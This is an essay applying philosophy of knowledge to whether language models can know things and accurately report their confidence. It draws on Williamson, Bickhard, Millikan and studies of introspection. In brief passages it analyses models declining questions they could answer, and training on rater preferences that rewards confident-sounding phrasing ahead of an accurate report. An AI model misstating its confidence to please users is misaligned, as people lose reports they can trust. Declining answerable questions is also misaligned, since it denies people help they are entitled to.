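*Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) quantifies the gap using the example of an unmarked clock with a single hand. Suppose the clock has 60 positions, the hand points to 20, and a viewer at some distance can tell only that it is at 19, 20 or 21. Wherever the hand is, she can rule out every position except that one and its two neighbours. She knows a claim if it is true at every position she can't rule out.

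She therefore knows that the hand is at 19, 20 or 21. If it were at 21, she couldn't rule out 22, so she wouldn't know this. If it were at 19, she couldn't rule out 18, and again she wouldn't know it. She knows that the hand is in this range only if it is at 20. Her evidence leaves all three positions open, and if they are equally likely, the chance that she knows this is one in three.

| Claim | Chance that it is true | Positions at which she would know it | Chance that she knows it |
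|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly at 20 | 1/3 | none | 0 |
| Between 19 and 21 | 1 | 20 | 1/3 |
| Between 18 and 21 | 1 | 19, 20 | 2/3 |
| Between 18 and 22 | 1 | 19, 20, 21 | 1 |

The chances are based on her evidence when the hand is at 20. The last three claims are all certain for her, but the chance that she *knows* them ranges from one in three to certainty. She can be sure that she knows the last claim because it leaves a minute to spare on each side.

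In general, if she can't rule out any position within *h* steps of the true one, then 2*h* + 1 positions remain open, and she knows the most precise claim available to her at only one of them:

chance that she knows it = 1 ÷ (2h + 1)

The chance is one in three if *h* is 1, and one in 21 if the clock has finer positions and *h* is 10. Williamson points out that a stricter standard for knowledge doesn't help, because it only makes *h* larger. Better reasoning wouldn't help either, because his viewer is already a perfect logician and is limited by her eyesight.

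In practice she wouldn't know the exact size of her margin either. Suppose the chance that it has its actual value is *m*, and that it is otherwise as likely to be smaller as larger. If it is larger, she doesn't know the claim. If it is smaller, the chance that she knows it is at most 1. If it has its actual value, the chance is less than one half, as before. So

chance that she knows it ≤ (1 − m)/2 + m/2 = 1/2.

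*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that the example makes non-standard assumptions about errors of observation. In an ordinary measurement, readings scatter at random around the true value. A viewer whose reading is 21 could conclude that the hand is between 20 and 22. That range depends on her reading, which she has, and not on the hand's true position, so she could apparently know which range she was entitled to. Williamson's reply to other critics contains a possible answer, since he denies there that positions she can't tell apart must look exactly the same to her. If she can't tell a reading of 21 from one of 22, the same problem arises for her reading. This seems right for a person glancing at a clock. A model that produces an exact number inside its computation is closer to an instrument with a dial, but it would still need a way to read that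 number accurately when it reports.

### What this means for a model's reports

If knowledge requires truth, no signal inside a model can show by itself that the model knows something. Suppose a model learns the name of a town's mayor, who resigns a month after training ends. If a user asks for the mayor's name the day before the resignation and again the day after, the model can compute the same activations, give the same answer and state the same confidence. But it knows the answer only on the first day, because by the second the answer is false. A probe of those activations would give the same reading both times. Probes can still be useful because most facts don't change overnight, but their accuracy depends partly on that stability.

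Honest reports will also go wrong near the boundary between knowing and not knowing. If a model's internal signal has limited precision, it won't distinguish some answers the model barely knows from some it just falls short of knowing. If the model gives the same report for both, it will either claim knowledge it lacks or deny knowledge it has. Testers should therefore expect some errors even from a model that reports its signal faithfully, though the argument doesn't show how many. Nor does the argument excuse confident falsehoods, since the viewer's claim about the clock hand is true and she is unsure only whether she knows it.

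Overly cautious errors are harder to classify. In Colin Radford's 1966 example, Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing. He correctly answers that Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right too, because he once learned the dates, though he has forgotten the lessons. Radford concludes that Albert knows the date without believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief, and others that he is too unsure to know the date.

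Models that decline questions they could have answered raise the same issue. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, may have been able to answer some of the AA-Omniscience questions it declined. If Radford is right about Albert, "I don't know" could be a false report on those questions, but it could be true if knowledge requires more confidence than Albert had.

"I am 80% sure" also makes a different claim from "I know". A model that is right to say it is 80% sure will still be wrong about one time in five, but a single false answer refutes "I know". Raising the percentage doesn't turn the first claim into a claim to know. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be 99.9999% sure that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that probability depends on knowledge instead of replacing it, because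 the probabilities that matter in science are relative to evidence, and evidence is what one knows. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain must know something about the conditions, even though she doesn't know whether it will rain.

Whether someone knows something may even depend on the listener. In two cases Jason Stanley published in 2005, a woman remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on whether the bank opens this Saturday, she seems to know that it will. If she has a bill to pay and almost no money in her account, she seems not to know, though her evidence is the same. Philosophers dispute this reading. If it is right, a model can't tell whether "I know" is true without learning what the user will do with the answer. If the model reports 80% confidence instead, the user can judge whether that is enough.

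### Five definitions applied to language models

Testing whether a model knows something requires choosing a definition of knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned five philosophical accounts into conditions for language models, then asked philosophers and computer scientists how much they agreed with a plain-language version of each. The percentages below count the top two points of a five-point scale as agreement and the bottom two as disagreement.

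| Account | What a model needs in order to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and everything it implies, with no contradictions | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and has a justification | 47% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
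| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Useful prediction | The model is probably right about the claim and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge, even in a simple case. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B about platypuses. It answered that they are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. Because of this contradiction, the model doesn't pass the true-belief test for knowing that platypuses are mammals. It passes the justification test because, when asked to explain step by step, it answered that platypuses have fur and produce milk, and are unusual among mammals in laying eggs. It also passes the prediction test, since the generalisation about eggs is right for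 nearly all mammals. The true-belief test is probably too strict. Many people learned at school that mammals give birth to live young, and few would say that this stops them from knowing what a platypus is.

The low score for knowledge as a basic state is not good evidence against Williamson. The version that Fierro and colleagues credit to him drops the requirement of truth, so that in its most extreme form a model "knows" whatever it outputs. Williamson insists that nobody can know a falsehood, so he would presumably join the 84% in rejecting that version. He is also open to machine knowledge. Looking back on his book, he recalls allowing that young children, animals and "perhaps robots with AI" can know things.

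Fierro and colleagues asked 105 volunteers, including about 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, whether language models have knowledge now. Of the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought such models could have knowledge in theory. The researchers recruited mostly through mailing lists, and the 11% is about six people, so the survey gives only a rough picture of opinion in 2024.

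### Whether reliability is enough

An engineer might reply that these disputes don't matter for confidence reports, which only need to be reliable. The philosopher Edward Craig offers some support for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1990 that people have a concept of knowledge because they need to identify reliable informants. If he is right, a user who has measured a model's calibration and discrimination already has most of the information that people use the word "knows" to convey.

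This reply is largely right about numerical confidence. Researchers can compute a calibration error or an AUROC without deciding what knowledge is, and a confidence score that matches how often answers are right is useful whether or not those answers count as knowledge.

But reliability has to be measured over some set of cases, and the result depends on the set. In Kale's tests, the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts was about three times as high on local Marathi questions as on translated trivia. A question about a regional politician is both a factual question in Marathi and a question about local news, and estimates of how far to trust the model differ greatly depending on which description is used. Reliabilists face the same difficulty in saying which process produced a belief.

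A good record can also depend on favourable conditions, as the driver's record of recognising barns did before he entered the county with the false fronts. The idea of safety is useful here even to someone who doesn't care how knowledge is defined, because it suggests testing whether an answer would still have been right in slightly different circumstances. Kim and colleagues' method of rewording questions partly does this. If a model answers one wording correctly and the next four incorrectly, its correct answer was not safe.

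Reliability alone also doesn't settle when a model should answer without qualification. Williamson argues that people should assert only what they know, and listeners usually take a plain statement as permission to stop checking. Under AA-Omniscience's scoring, answering at 51% confidence can be the best choice, but a user who reads the answer as "I know" will be misled almost half the time.

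## Whether knowledge is built through interaction

Philosophers who define knowledge, and those who think it has no definition, mostly ask what separates knowing from merely being right. Others first ask how a mind can be right or wrong about anything, and answer that it does so by acting on the world and finding out what happens. If they are right, a system that has only read about the world is badly placed to know things, and perhaps even worse placed to report what it knows.

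### Piaget

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described a young infant's knowledge as a set of action schemes, or repeatable ways of acting, such as sucking, grasping and looking. An infant who meets a new object tries an existing scheme on it, which Piaget called assimilation. If the scheme fails, perhaps because a ball is too big for one hand, the infant changes the scheme, which he called accommodation. Knowledge grows as infants revise their schemes and combine them into larger ones.

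In *The interactivist model*, Bickhard (2009) restates Piaget's account of how a child represents a toy block. The child can look at the block, turn it over to see the back, chew it or drop it, and each of these actions makes others possible. This network of possibilities survives when she goes into the next room or puts the block in a toy box, because she can return or open the box, but not if someone burns the block. On this account, representing an object means having a stable network of possible actions like this one.

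Piaget also argued that knowledge can't be a copy of the world, because we would already have to know the world to make the copy. As stated, the argument works only against copying that requires knowledge, and a camera copies a scene without knowing anything about it. But the photograph means nothing to the camera, and in his theory, interactivism, Bickhard tries to explain what would have to be different for the photograph to mean something to it.

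### Why inner symbols are not enough

Bickhard argues against what he calls encodingism, the assumption that the most basic representations are inner items that stand for things. He accepts that such stand-ins exist, as in Morse code, where three dots stand for "s". This is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters. But the dots mean "s" only to someone who already knows the dots, the letter and the connection between them. A code gets its meaning from what its users already understand, so meaning can't begin with codes.

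He thinks the same is true of natural correlations. A count of neutrinos in a mine carries information about fusion in the Sun, but only for physicists who know about both. Correlations are also too plentiful to determine on their own what someone represents. When someone looks at a table, her brain activity correlates with the table, the light in front of her eyes, the table as it was yesterday, and the exploding stars that made the table's atoms.

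Similarly, a probe predicted Gemma's stated confidence from activations that had no effect on it. The correlation was informative to Kumaran and colleagues, who knew the activations tracked confidence, but the model apparently made no use of it.

Bickhard's other main objection is that encodingism can't explain how a system detects its own errors. To check an inner symbol against the thing it stands for, a system would need some other access to that thing, but under encodingism it has only more symbols. Sceptics have long used this argument to claim that nobody can detect their own errors. Bickhard uses it against encodingism instead, because people and animals learn from their errors, which requires detecting them.

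He proposes that a representation is an anticipation of how an interaction will go. A frog that detects a fly is ready to flick its tongue and eat. If it catches nothing, its activity departs from the course it had prepared for, and the anticipation turns out false for the frog itself. The frog doesn't need an independent view of the fly to find this out, because the anticipated and actual courses are both processes inside the frog. The anticipation is still about the world, since it succeeds only under certain conditions. *Beyond the mirror* (2024), an interactivist article on how children learn to reflect, gives the example of reaching for a coffee cup, which presupposes that the cup isn't broken even if the person never considers this.

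A thermostat with a fault alarm seems to meet these conditions too. It turns on the heating and signals a fault if the room stays cold, but few people would say that it represents anything. Bickhard can exclude the thermostat because he allows representation only in systems that act to keep themselves going, as living things do. This restriction also excludes current language models, however well they perform. His theory makes two claims that should be assessed separately. The first is that a system represents something only if it can detect when its own anticipations are false. The second is that only self-maintaining systems represent at all. The first might give us reason to expect a model's reports to be inaccurate, but the second does not.

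Pretraining partly satisfies the condition about error, since each next-token prediction can be wrong. But the text is fixed, so a prediction doesn't affect what comes next, and software outside the model checks it. After training, a model that gives a false answer usually learns nothing from it unless a user or a tool points out the mistake. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, calls the standard approach to representation "logically incoherent". His arguments support a weaker conclusion that many researchers who study models' activations would accept, that correlation is not enough for representation.

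### Levels of knowing

If knowing consists in interacting successfully with the world, it doesn't automatically include knowledge of itself. Bickhard imagines a system that tries an action three times before giving up. The system contains an instance of the number three but can't represent the number, because it interacts with its surroundings and not with its own workings. A second system could represent the number by interacting with the first, much as the first interacts with the world. A third could interact with the second, and so on. Bickhard calls these levels of knowing.

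*Beyond the mirror* applies the idea to children. A two-year-old who looks for a hidden toy acts on the fact that objects continue to exist, but can't yet think about that fact. Similarly, according to the article, a child at this level has a self without knowing it. She may prefer toy cars to dolls long before she can think about her preference and plan how to get other children to play with cars. Children become able to reflect in this way at about three and a half to four years, according to the article, as the brain matures.

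As evidence, it cites an experiment with leaning blocks. An experimenter holds a block at 45 degrees and asks a child whether it will fall when released, then does the same with a second block. The experimenter then leans the two blocks against each other and asks again. Three-year-olds get this last question wrong, while nearly all four- and five-year-olds get it right. The interactivists conclude that the older children can represent the relation of mutual support. A follow-up study favoured this explanation over improvements in memory, self-control or mental flexibility. But the experiment tests reasoning about blocks, so it is evidence about self-knowledge only if both depend on the same ability, as the theory claims.

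On this theory, a model's confidence statement would express knowledge of its own knowing only if one process in the model interacted with another and could be wrong about it. The mechanism Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma doesn't clearly qualify, because information flows only from the answer to the confidence score. A model that works through a problem twice and gets different results comes closer, because it has tested how it answers.

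Even so, such a test measures only how consistently the model answers. This may be why, in the experiments by Yax and colleagues, trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy on unfamiliar subjects. To learn whether an answer is true, the model would have to look it up or be corrected.

### The objection from infants

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke holds that infants have "core knowledge" of objects, numbers and other basic matters before they have had much chance to learn by acting. In a 1985 experiment, Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung up and back like a drawbridge, with a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the hidden box than when it stopped at the box. Five-month-olds have handled very little, and Piaget thought children came to understand hidden objects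 later, through searching and handling.

Bickhard replies to a more general nativist argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that learners can only combine and test concepts they already have, so the basic ones must be innate. Bickhard points out that no representations existed in the early universe, so some process must have produced the first ones. If evolution could do this, Fodor has to explain why a developing brain can't, and Bickhard finds no explanation in Fodor's work.

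This is a good reply to Fodor, but Spelke relies on experiments and doesn't need to claim that learning new concepts is impossible. Interactivists can answer her by distinguishing between acting in line with a fact and representing it. An infant may be visually prepared for the screen to stop without having any concept of a lasting object. Infants also interact with the world by looking, well before they can grasp things. Some psychologists doubt that the infants were surprised, and think they may simply have preferred to watch the larger movement.

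If the usual reading of the experiment is right, it is strong evidence against Piaget's timetable. It is less of a problem for Bickhard, whose theory allows evolution to supply some anticipations, though not ready-made symbols. But that allowance weakens any simple argument against language models, because if an animal can begin life with useful anticipations that its own actions didn't build, then showing that a model got its information from text doesn't by itself show that the information is unusable.

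### Whether people infer their own states

Interactivists hold that self-knowledge develops later than knowledge of the world. In *How We Know Our Minds*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik (1993) argues that self-knowledge also uses the same methods as knowledge of other people. In one experiment she discusses, children see a closed sweet box, say it contains sweets, and then discover that it holds pencils. When asked what they had thought was in the box before it was opened, many three-year-olds say "pencils". They make the same mistake about what another child would think. Gopnik concludes that children learn a theory of how minds work and apply it to themselves as well as to others. She compares adults' feeling that they see their own thoughts directly to a chess master's impression, after years of practice, of seeing at a glance that a position is weak.

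In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers makes a related argument about adults. He holds that people have one faculty for understanding minds, which evolved for dealing with others. It receives perceptions, mental images, inner speech and feelings, but not judgements or decisions, so a person must infer what she has decided from this evidence, which she does too quickly to notice. Other philosophers disagree. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed in 2003 that a simple mechanism takes whatever a person believes and produces the belief that she believes it. Gopnik's experiment can't rule this out, because it tests children's reports of a past belief, and a mechanism that detects current beliefs might keep no record of old ones.

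Much of the evidence that people misreport their own minds comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the pair they thought was best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and about 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. In another study, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but they explained their choice with reasons such as "my mother uses it".

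Nisbett and Wilson also asked outsiders what would influence people in such situations, and the outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' own explanations. They inferred that the participants had not observed the causes of their behaviour, and had relied on common ideas about what usually causes it. The privileged-access experiments on language models also compare self-reports with outsiders' guesses.

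This conclusion has limits. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people have access to the *processes* behind their choices, but accepted that people often know what they are feeling, thinking about or paying attention to. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts quite accurately while working on a problem, and go wrong mainly when someone later asks for reasons they never attended to. Also, the stocking result shows that position affected choices overall, not that it affected every shopper. About 25% of shoppers would have chosen the pair on the far right even if position had no effect, so many who chose it may have been correct to say that position had not influenced them.

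A model that says "I'm 60% sure" is reporting a state, and if it adds "because the name is rare", it is also reporting a cause. The human evidence gives more reason to distrust the explanation than the number. It also suggests that inference can be a sound way to gain self-knowledge. But a person who infers how reliable she is can draw on years of finding out that she was wrong, while a model usually begins a conversation with no record of how its earlier answers turned out, apart from whatever training has left in its parameters.

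### Knowledge without contact with the world

Those who apply these ideas to language models disagree about how much the models lack. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul say that the models have "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities, and contrast it with people's "worldly" knowledge. In work from 2026, the philosopher L.A. Paul links what animals know to their contact with the world and says that a model's instrumental knowledge depends on its reliability.

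If Paul is right, a model's report that it knows something is a claim about its own reliability, which testers can check by measuring calibration and discrimination. But a system that has no contact with the things it knows about can become unreliable without detecting the change. An animal that returns to a dried-up spring finds out that the water has gone, while a model gets no signal when a mayor whose name it learned in training resigns.

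Birhane and McGann (2024) take a harsher view in *Large Models of What?*, where they deny that models are linguistic agents. They belong to the enactive school of cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together and written text as only a partial record of it. In their view, people speak as living bodies, take part in shared activities, and always have something at stake, such as their standing with others, and models lack all of this.

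Their argument most relevant to self-reports concerns how people repair misunderstandings. They cite research showing that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds. People can do this because they notice what they don't know and sense when a conversation is going wrong. They argue that a model, which risks nothing by being wrong, is under no pressure to notice these things. They compare talking to a model with exploring a computer game that endlessly generates new landscape as the player walks, but in which any object blurs when the player gets too close. They conclude that models fabricate even when their text is accurate, because the same process produces accurate and inaccurate text.

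The claim about a single process is partly wrong. The name-recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma influence whether it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon can pick out questions it would get wrong, which also shows that a model with nothing at stake can respond to gaps in its knowledge, at least when the prompt asks for caution. Birhane and McGann could reply that abstaining on a test is not the same as caring whether one is understood. But that objection would concern whether models are agents and wouldn't imply that models' confidence reports are inaccurate.

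### Stating a rule and following it

Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, grants that models have knowledge in a practical sense, much as a book contains knowledge, but argues that they don't act on it. In his main example, a chatbot can recite all the rules of chess, including obscure ones, and play fairly well for a while, then make an illegal move. According to Broersen, it learned the rules from descriptions and its moves from records of games, and it has no mechanism that makes its moves follow the rules.

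Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on books that state the rules wrongly but contain only legal games. The model would play by one set of rules and recite another, without any sign of conflict. He infers that when an ordinary model's statements and behaviour agree, it is because the people who wrote its training text acted on what they knew. More training would make the agreement closer, but wouldn't cause the model's behaviour to follow from its knowledge.

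Broersen extends the argument to self-reports. He writes that a chatbot's description of its own abilities comes from what developers taught it in post-training, because the model can't introspect or observe its own actions. He acknowledges that people also fail to act on what they know. But when someone points this out, they give reasons, change their behaviour or revise their opinion, whereas a chatbot may apologise and then repeat the mistake.

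The thought experiment shows that learning to predict text doesn't guarantee a link between stated knowledge and behaviour, but not that every model lacks one. Broersen concedes in a footnote that an instruction in a prompt does guide a model's behaviour. A rule the model writes down before it acts should be able to do the same, since the model's own text becomes part of its later input. Models that reason in writing can therefore use stated knowledge in a way his argument largely overlooks, even if they don't always do so.

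In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. One of Davies's conditions is causal systematicity, which roughly requires that a pattern of related behaviour have a common internal cause. For example, one internal structure might explain a model's answers to many different questions about Paris. Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions, but Budding argues that certain features of language models allow them to. If so, models have some of the causal structure that Broersen thinks they lack, but that structure doesn't necessarily connect what a model says about its abilities to how it performs.

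Broersen's chess example matters for self-reports, even if his general conclusion is too strong, because a system's claim "I know the rules" can be true when "I will play only legal moves" is false. A good record on one kind of statement is therefore not enough reason to trust the other.

### Other people's experience, and tools

Defenders of models have two main replies to the objection that models lack contact with the world. The first is that text records other people's interactions. Someone who has never been to Idaho can learn about its rodeo hall of fame from people who have, and most of what anyone knows about history comes from reading. Training text also includes many records of failure, such as bug reports, corrections and accounts of failed experiments.

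Interactivists can reply that human readers understand these records because they have interacted with similar things. Someone who has never seen a rodeo has still seen horses, or at least animals, and has fallen over. This may be a good reason to deny that models understand text as people do. Self-reports raise a more specific problem, because a model's confidence ought to depend on which questions *it* gets wrong, and a record of other people's mistakes shows which questions people find hard. This is why Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic for their experiment on GPT-3.

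The other reply is that many models no longer learn only from text. Developers also train them to use tools. For example, a model may write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and it gets a reward if the program eventually passes its tests. Unlike in pretraining, the model's actions affect what it sees next. A failed test can also contradict something the model has just written, such as a claim that the program will work. This training meets Bickhard's condition about detecting error much better than pretraining does, although the model still isn't a self-maintaining system in his sense.

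### A test

If knowledge is built through interaction, a model should report its knowledge more accurately where it has acted and been corrected than where it has only read. A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests how to test this. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except during sessions in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards, the kittens that had walked judged depth normally, but those that had ridden could do so only after some time moving about freely.

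For language models, researchers could invent a computer program with unfamiliar commands and train three copies of one model on it.

- The actor would use the program, see the results and receive a reward for completing tasks.
- The reader would train on full transcripts of the actor's sessions, including its mistakes.
- The student would train only on the manual.

None of the copies would be trained to state confidence. The researchers would adjust the amount of training until all three completed about the same share of new tasks, so that differences in skill didn't distort the comparison. Each copy would then estimate its chance of completing further tasks, attempt them, and report its confidence that it had succeeded.

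If the actor's estimates separated its successes from its failures better than the reader's did, acting would have added something that a record of the same events could not. If the actor and the reader did equally well and both did better than the student, a written record of consequences would be enough. If none of the copies could judge its own success until researchers rewarded accurate confidence, that would favour the view that reports follow training.

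### What the existing evidence shows

The closest existing evidence counts against the simple form of the prediction. Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers. It acted and received feedback over many questions, but its stated confidence became uninformative. Its reports improved only when the researchers also rewarded accurate confidence.

Bickhard's levels of knowing offer an explanation. The reward depended on whether the model's answers were correct and never on what it said about them, so the model could write "100%" every time without consequence. Interactivists should therefore predict improvement only where the outcome also tests the report. This is more plausible, but it is almost the same as the third view's prediction about rewards.

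The two views still differ over whether the model has to act for itself. Steyvers and colleagues and Cacioli improved models' confidence reports using a record of the models' own answers, which the researchers compiled and the models learned from as text. This suggests that a model can learn how reliable it is from a written record, provided the record covers its own answers. Acting might still have a further benefit, but neither experiment tested this by including a copy that learned by acting.

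Attempting a task sometimes helps a model judge its own performance, even without correction. In Kale's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its performance in mathematics better after attempting the problems than before. But its judgement of its answers to logic puzzles was worse than its forecasts, and several models Barkan and colleagues tested grew more overconfident during long tasks.

None of these studies compared learning by acting with learning by reading on the same material at equal accuracy. Comparisons between existing subjects can't substitute for that comparison. A model may judge its programming ability more accurately than its knowledge of Marathi politics, for instance, but it will also have read far more about programming.

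### Trusting a report on either account

Williamson and Bickhard both separate knowing something from knowing that one knows it, but for very different reasons. Williamson argues that nobody can discriminate perfectly between knowing and just falling short, while Bickhard argues that knowing that one knows requires a further process that interacts with the original one. On either account, a model might have knowledge that it reports badly, so an answer of "I don't know" doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing.

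Both accounts also make the truth of a report depend on the world outside the model. Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood, and Bickhard holds that an anticipation is false if the conditions it presupposes don't hold. A model that names someone who has resigned as the current mayor is therefore wrong on both accounts, regardless of its activations.

Williamson and Bickhard differ over a model trained only on text. Williamson's account does not rule out such a model knowing that Elizabeth I died in 1603, since people learn such facts from books too. Bickhard would say that the sentence is about Elizabeth for its human readers, but that nothing in the model is about her. On his view, a well-calibrated confidence score would resemble the neutrino count in the mine, which is very useful to people who have established what it correlates with. A user deciding how far to rely on the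 score could accept either description.

If a model claims that a program works, Williamson would ask whether its evidence is good enough for knowledge, including whether it could easily have been wrong. Bickhard would ask whether the model had done anything that could have shown it to be wrong. If the model has only read the code, it has weak evidence on Williamson's account and an untested anticipation on Bickhard's. Running the program on demanding tests would improve the evidence and test the anticipation.

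## Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution gives people an apparent reason to trust their own sense of certainty. An animal that wrongly felt sure the ice would hold drowned, and one that doubted its memory of a good food store went hungry. The argument is that, over many generations, selection kept the animals whose sense of what they knew roughly matched what they did know. By the same argument, a language model's confidence should be roughly sound, because training also keeps what works and discards what doesn't.

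If this argument worked, it would justify some trust in confidence reports even on questions nobody has tested. But it depends on two premises that are weaker than they look: that selection made evolved minds good judges of their own knowledge, and that training resembles selection in the relevant way.

### Campbell and the fit between minds and the world

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, the psychologist Donald Campbell coined the term "evolutionary epistemology" in 1974 for the attempt to answer questions about knowledge from an evolutionary point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* adds that he refused to be called the field's founder because he thought such ideas had been appearing for a hundred years.

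According to Stein and Lipton (1989), Campbell started from three cases of good fit: organisms fit their environments, visual perception fits the world, and scientific theories fit what they describe. He explained all three by blind variation and selective retention, in which variants arise without regard to which will succeed, and the successful ones remain.

Most training doesn't vary anything blindly. Gradient descent, the usual method, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would make the model's output better or worse, then moves each parameter in the better direction. Reinforcement learning comes closer to Campbell's description, because the model samples several responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. Park and colleagues' method, which scores many slightly altered copies of a model, comes closer still.

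Training would count as selection under a looser definition, in which selection is any process where whatever succeeds persists. But *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories, concedes that such a theory may be true by definition, so it would not show whether accurate confidence is among the things that succeed.

### Proper functions and Swampman

In 1984, the philosopher Ruth Millikan published a more precise way to connect a history of selection with getting things right. In her theory, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why earlier things of its kind survived or multiplied. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how teleological theories extend this idea to the mind, holding that what a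 mental state represents depends at least partly on such functions.

Functions explain how a representation can be wrong. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of brain cells that respond to edges in a visual scene. Natural selection kept these cells because their activity correlated with real edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. A correlation alone can be weak or strong, but it can't be mistaken.

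The usual test case for such theories is Swampman, which Donald Davidson described in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy walks to his house, seems to recognise his friends and talks just as he did. But selection never shaped any of its parts, so on Millikan's theory they have no functions, and nothing in its head is about anything. Many philosophers find that absurd and reject the theory. Millikan accepts the result, and Davidson, for different reasons, also denied that Swampman has thoughts.

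If Davidson had been right about 90% of the historical dates he felt 90% sure of, Swampman would be right about 90% of them too, because his brain works identically. Whether a mechanism's confidence is reliable depends on how it works now. Its history is only evidence of how it works, and is most useful when nobody can check the mechanism directly.

Language models have a history, so they aren't in Swampman's position, and several philosophers think that training gives their internal states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) that models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including the teleological one. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that an internal state carry information about the world, perhaps through a long chain that includes human writers, and that selection or learning kept the state because it carries that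 information. They think fine-tuning for factual accuracy meets the second condition, since states that help a model give true answers persist for that reason. They are more tentative about pretraining, which they think most plausibly meets the condition in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where a model trained only to predict legal moves can come to track the position of the pieces.

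*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes this. It argues that a pretrained model's activations represent only which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then directs them towards the human beliefs expressed in texts and by annotators, not towards the world.

The objection is strongest when human raters supply the reward. A rater who can't check an answer can only reward what she believes or likes. Suppose she prefers answers that begin with "I'm certain" because they sound competent. Training will strengthen whatever produced that phrase, and the phrase will survive because it pleased her. On Millikan's theory, pleasing her would then be its function, which it would fulfill even in front of a false answer. With a reward that compares stated confidence with the outcome, like the one Damani and colleagues used, the function would be accuracy, and the phrase in front of a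 false answer would be a malfunction. Developers may use both kinds of reward on one model, so a confidence report could have two conflicting functions.

A confidence report could have the function of being accurate and still usually be wrong. Millikan points out that the function of a sperm cell is to fertilise an egg, yet almost all sperm cells fail. Selection can preserve something that rarely works if its few successes matter enough. We can therefore use a theory of functions to define what counts as an error in a confidence report, but not to estimate how often errors occur.

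### When overconfidence wins

The premise about animals assumes that those with a mistaken view of themselves do worse. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler 2009, published in *Nature* in 2011) presents a mathematical model in which such animals often do better.

Two individuals can each claim a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual's expected gain is therefore

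chance of winning a fight × (r − c) − chance of losing a fight × c + chance of an unopposed claim × r.

Each individual makes a claim if it thinks it is stronger than the other. Both misjudge the other's strength, and in the simplest version their estimates are off by a fixed amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. An individual may also overrate or underrate its own strength. Johnson and Fowler worked out which biases would spread through a population and persist.

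If the ratio of *r* to *c* is above one and a half, only overconfidence persists, and everyone ends up overrating their own strength by exactly the size of their error about others. If the ratio is between one third and one and a half, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can persist, and so can an unbiased population if the error is small. If it is below one third, populations of underconfident individuals become possible.

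The upper threshold comes from a short calculation about a population of unbiased individuals and one newcomer who overrates itself by the size of the error. The newcomer behaves differently from the others in two kinds of contest.

- When it is stronger by less than the error, an unbiased individual would claim half the time, and the newcomer always claims. Its rival claims half the time and loses, so each extra claim brings *r* − *c*/2 on average.
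- When it is weaker by between one and two times the error, an unbiased individual would never claim, and the newcomer claims half the time. Its rival always claims, so each of these claims costs the newcomer *c*.

If the error is small, both kinds of contest are about equally common, and the newcomer's advantage is proportional to

½(r − c/2) − ½c = ½(r − 3c/2),

which is positive exactly when r/c is greater than 3/2. Overconfidence pays because cautious rivals leave prizes unclaimed.

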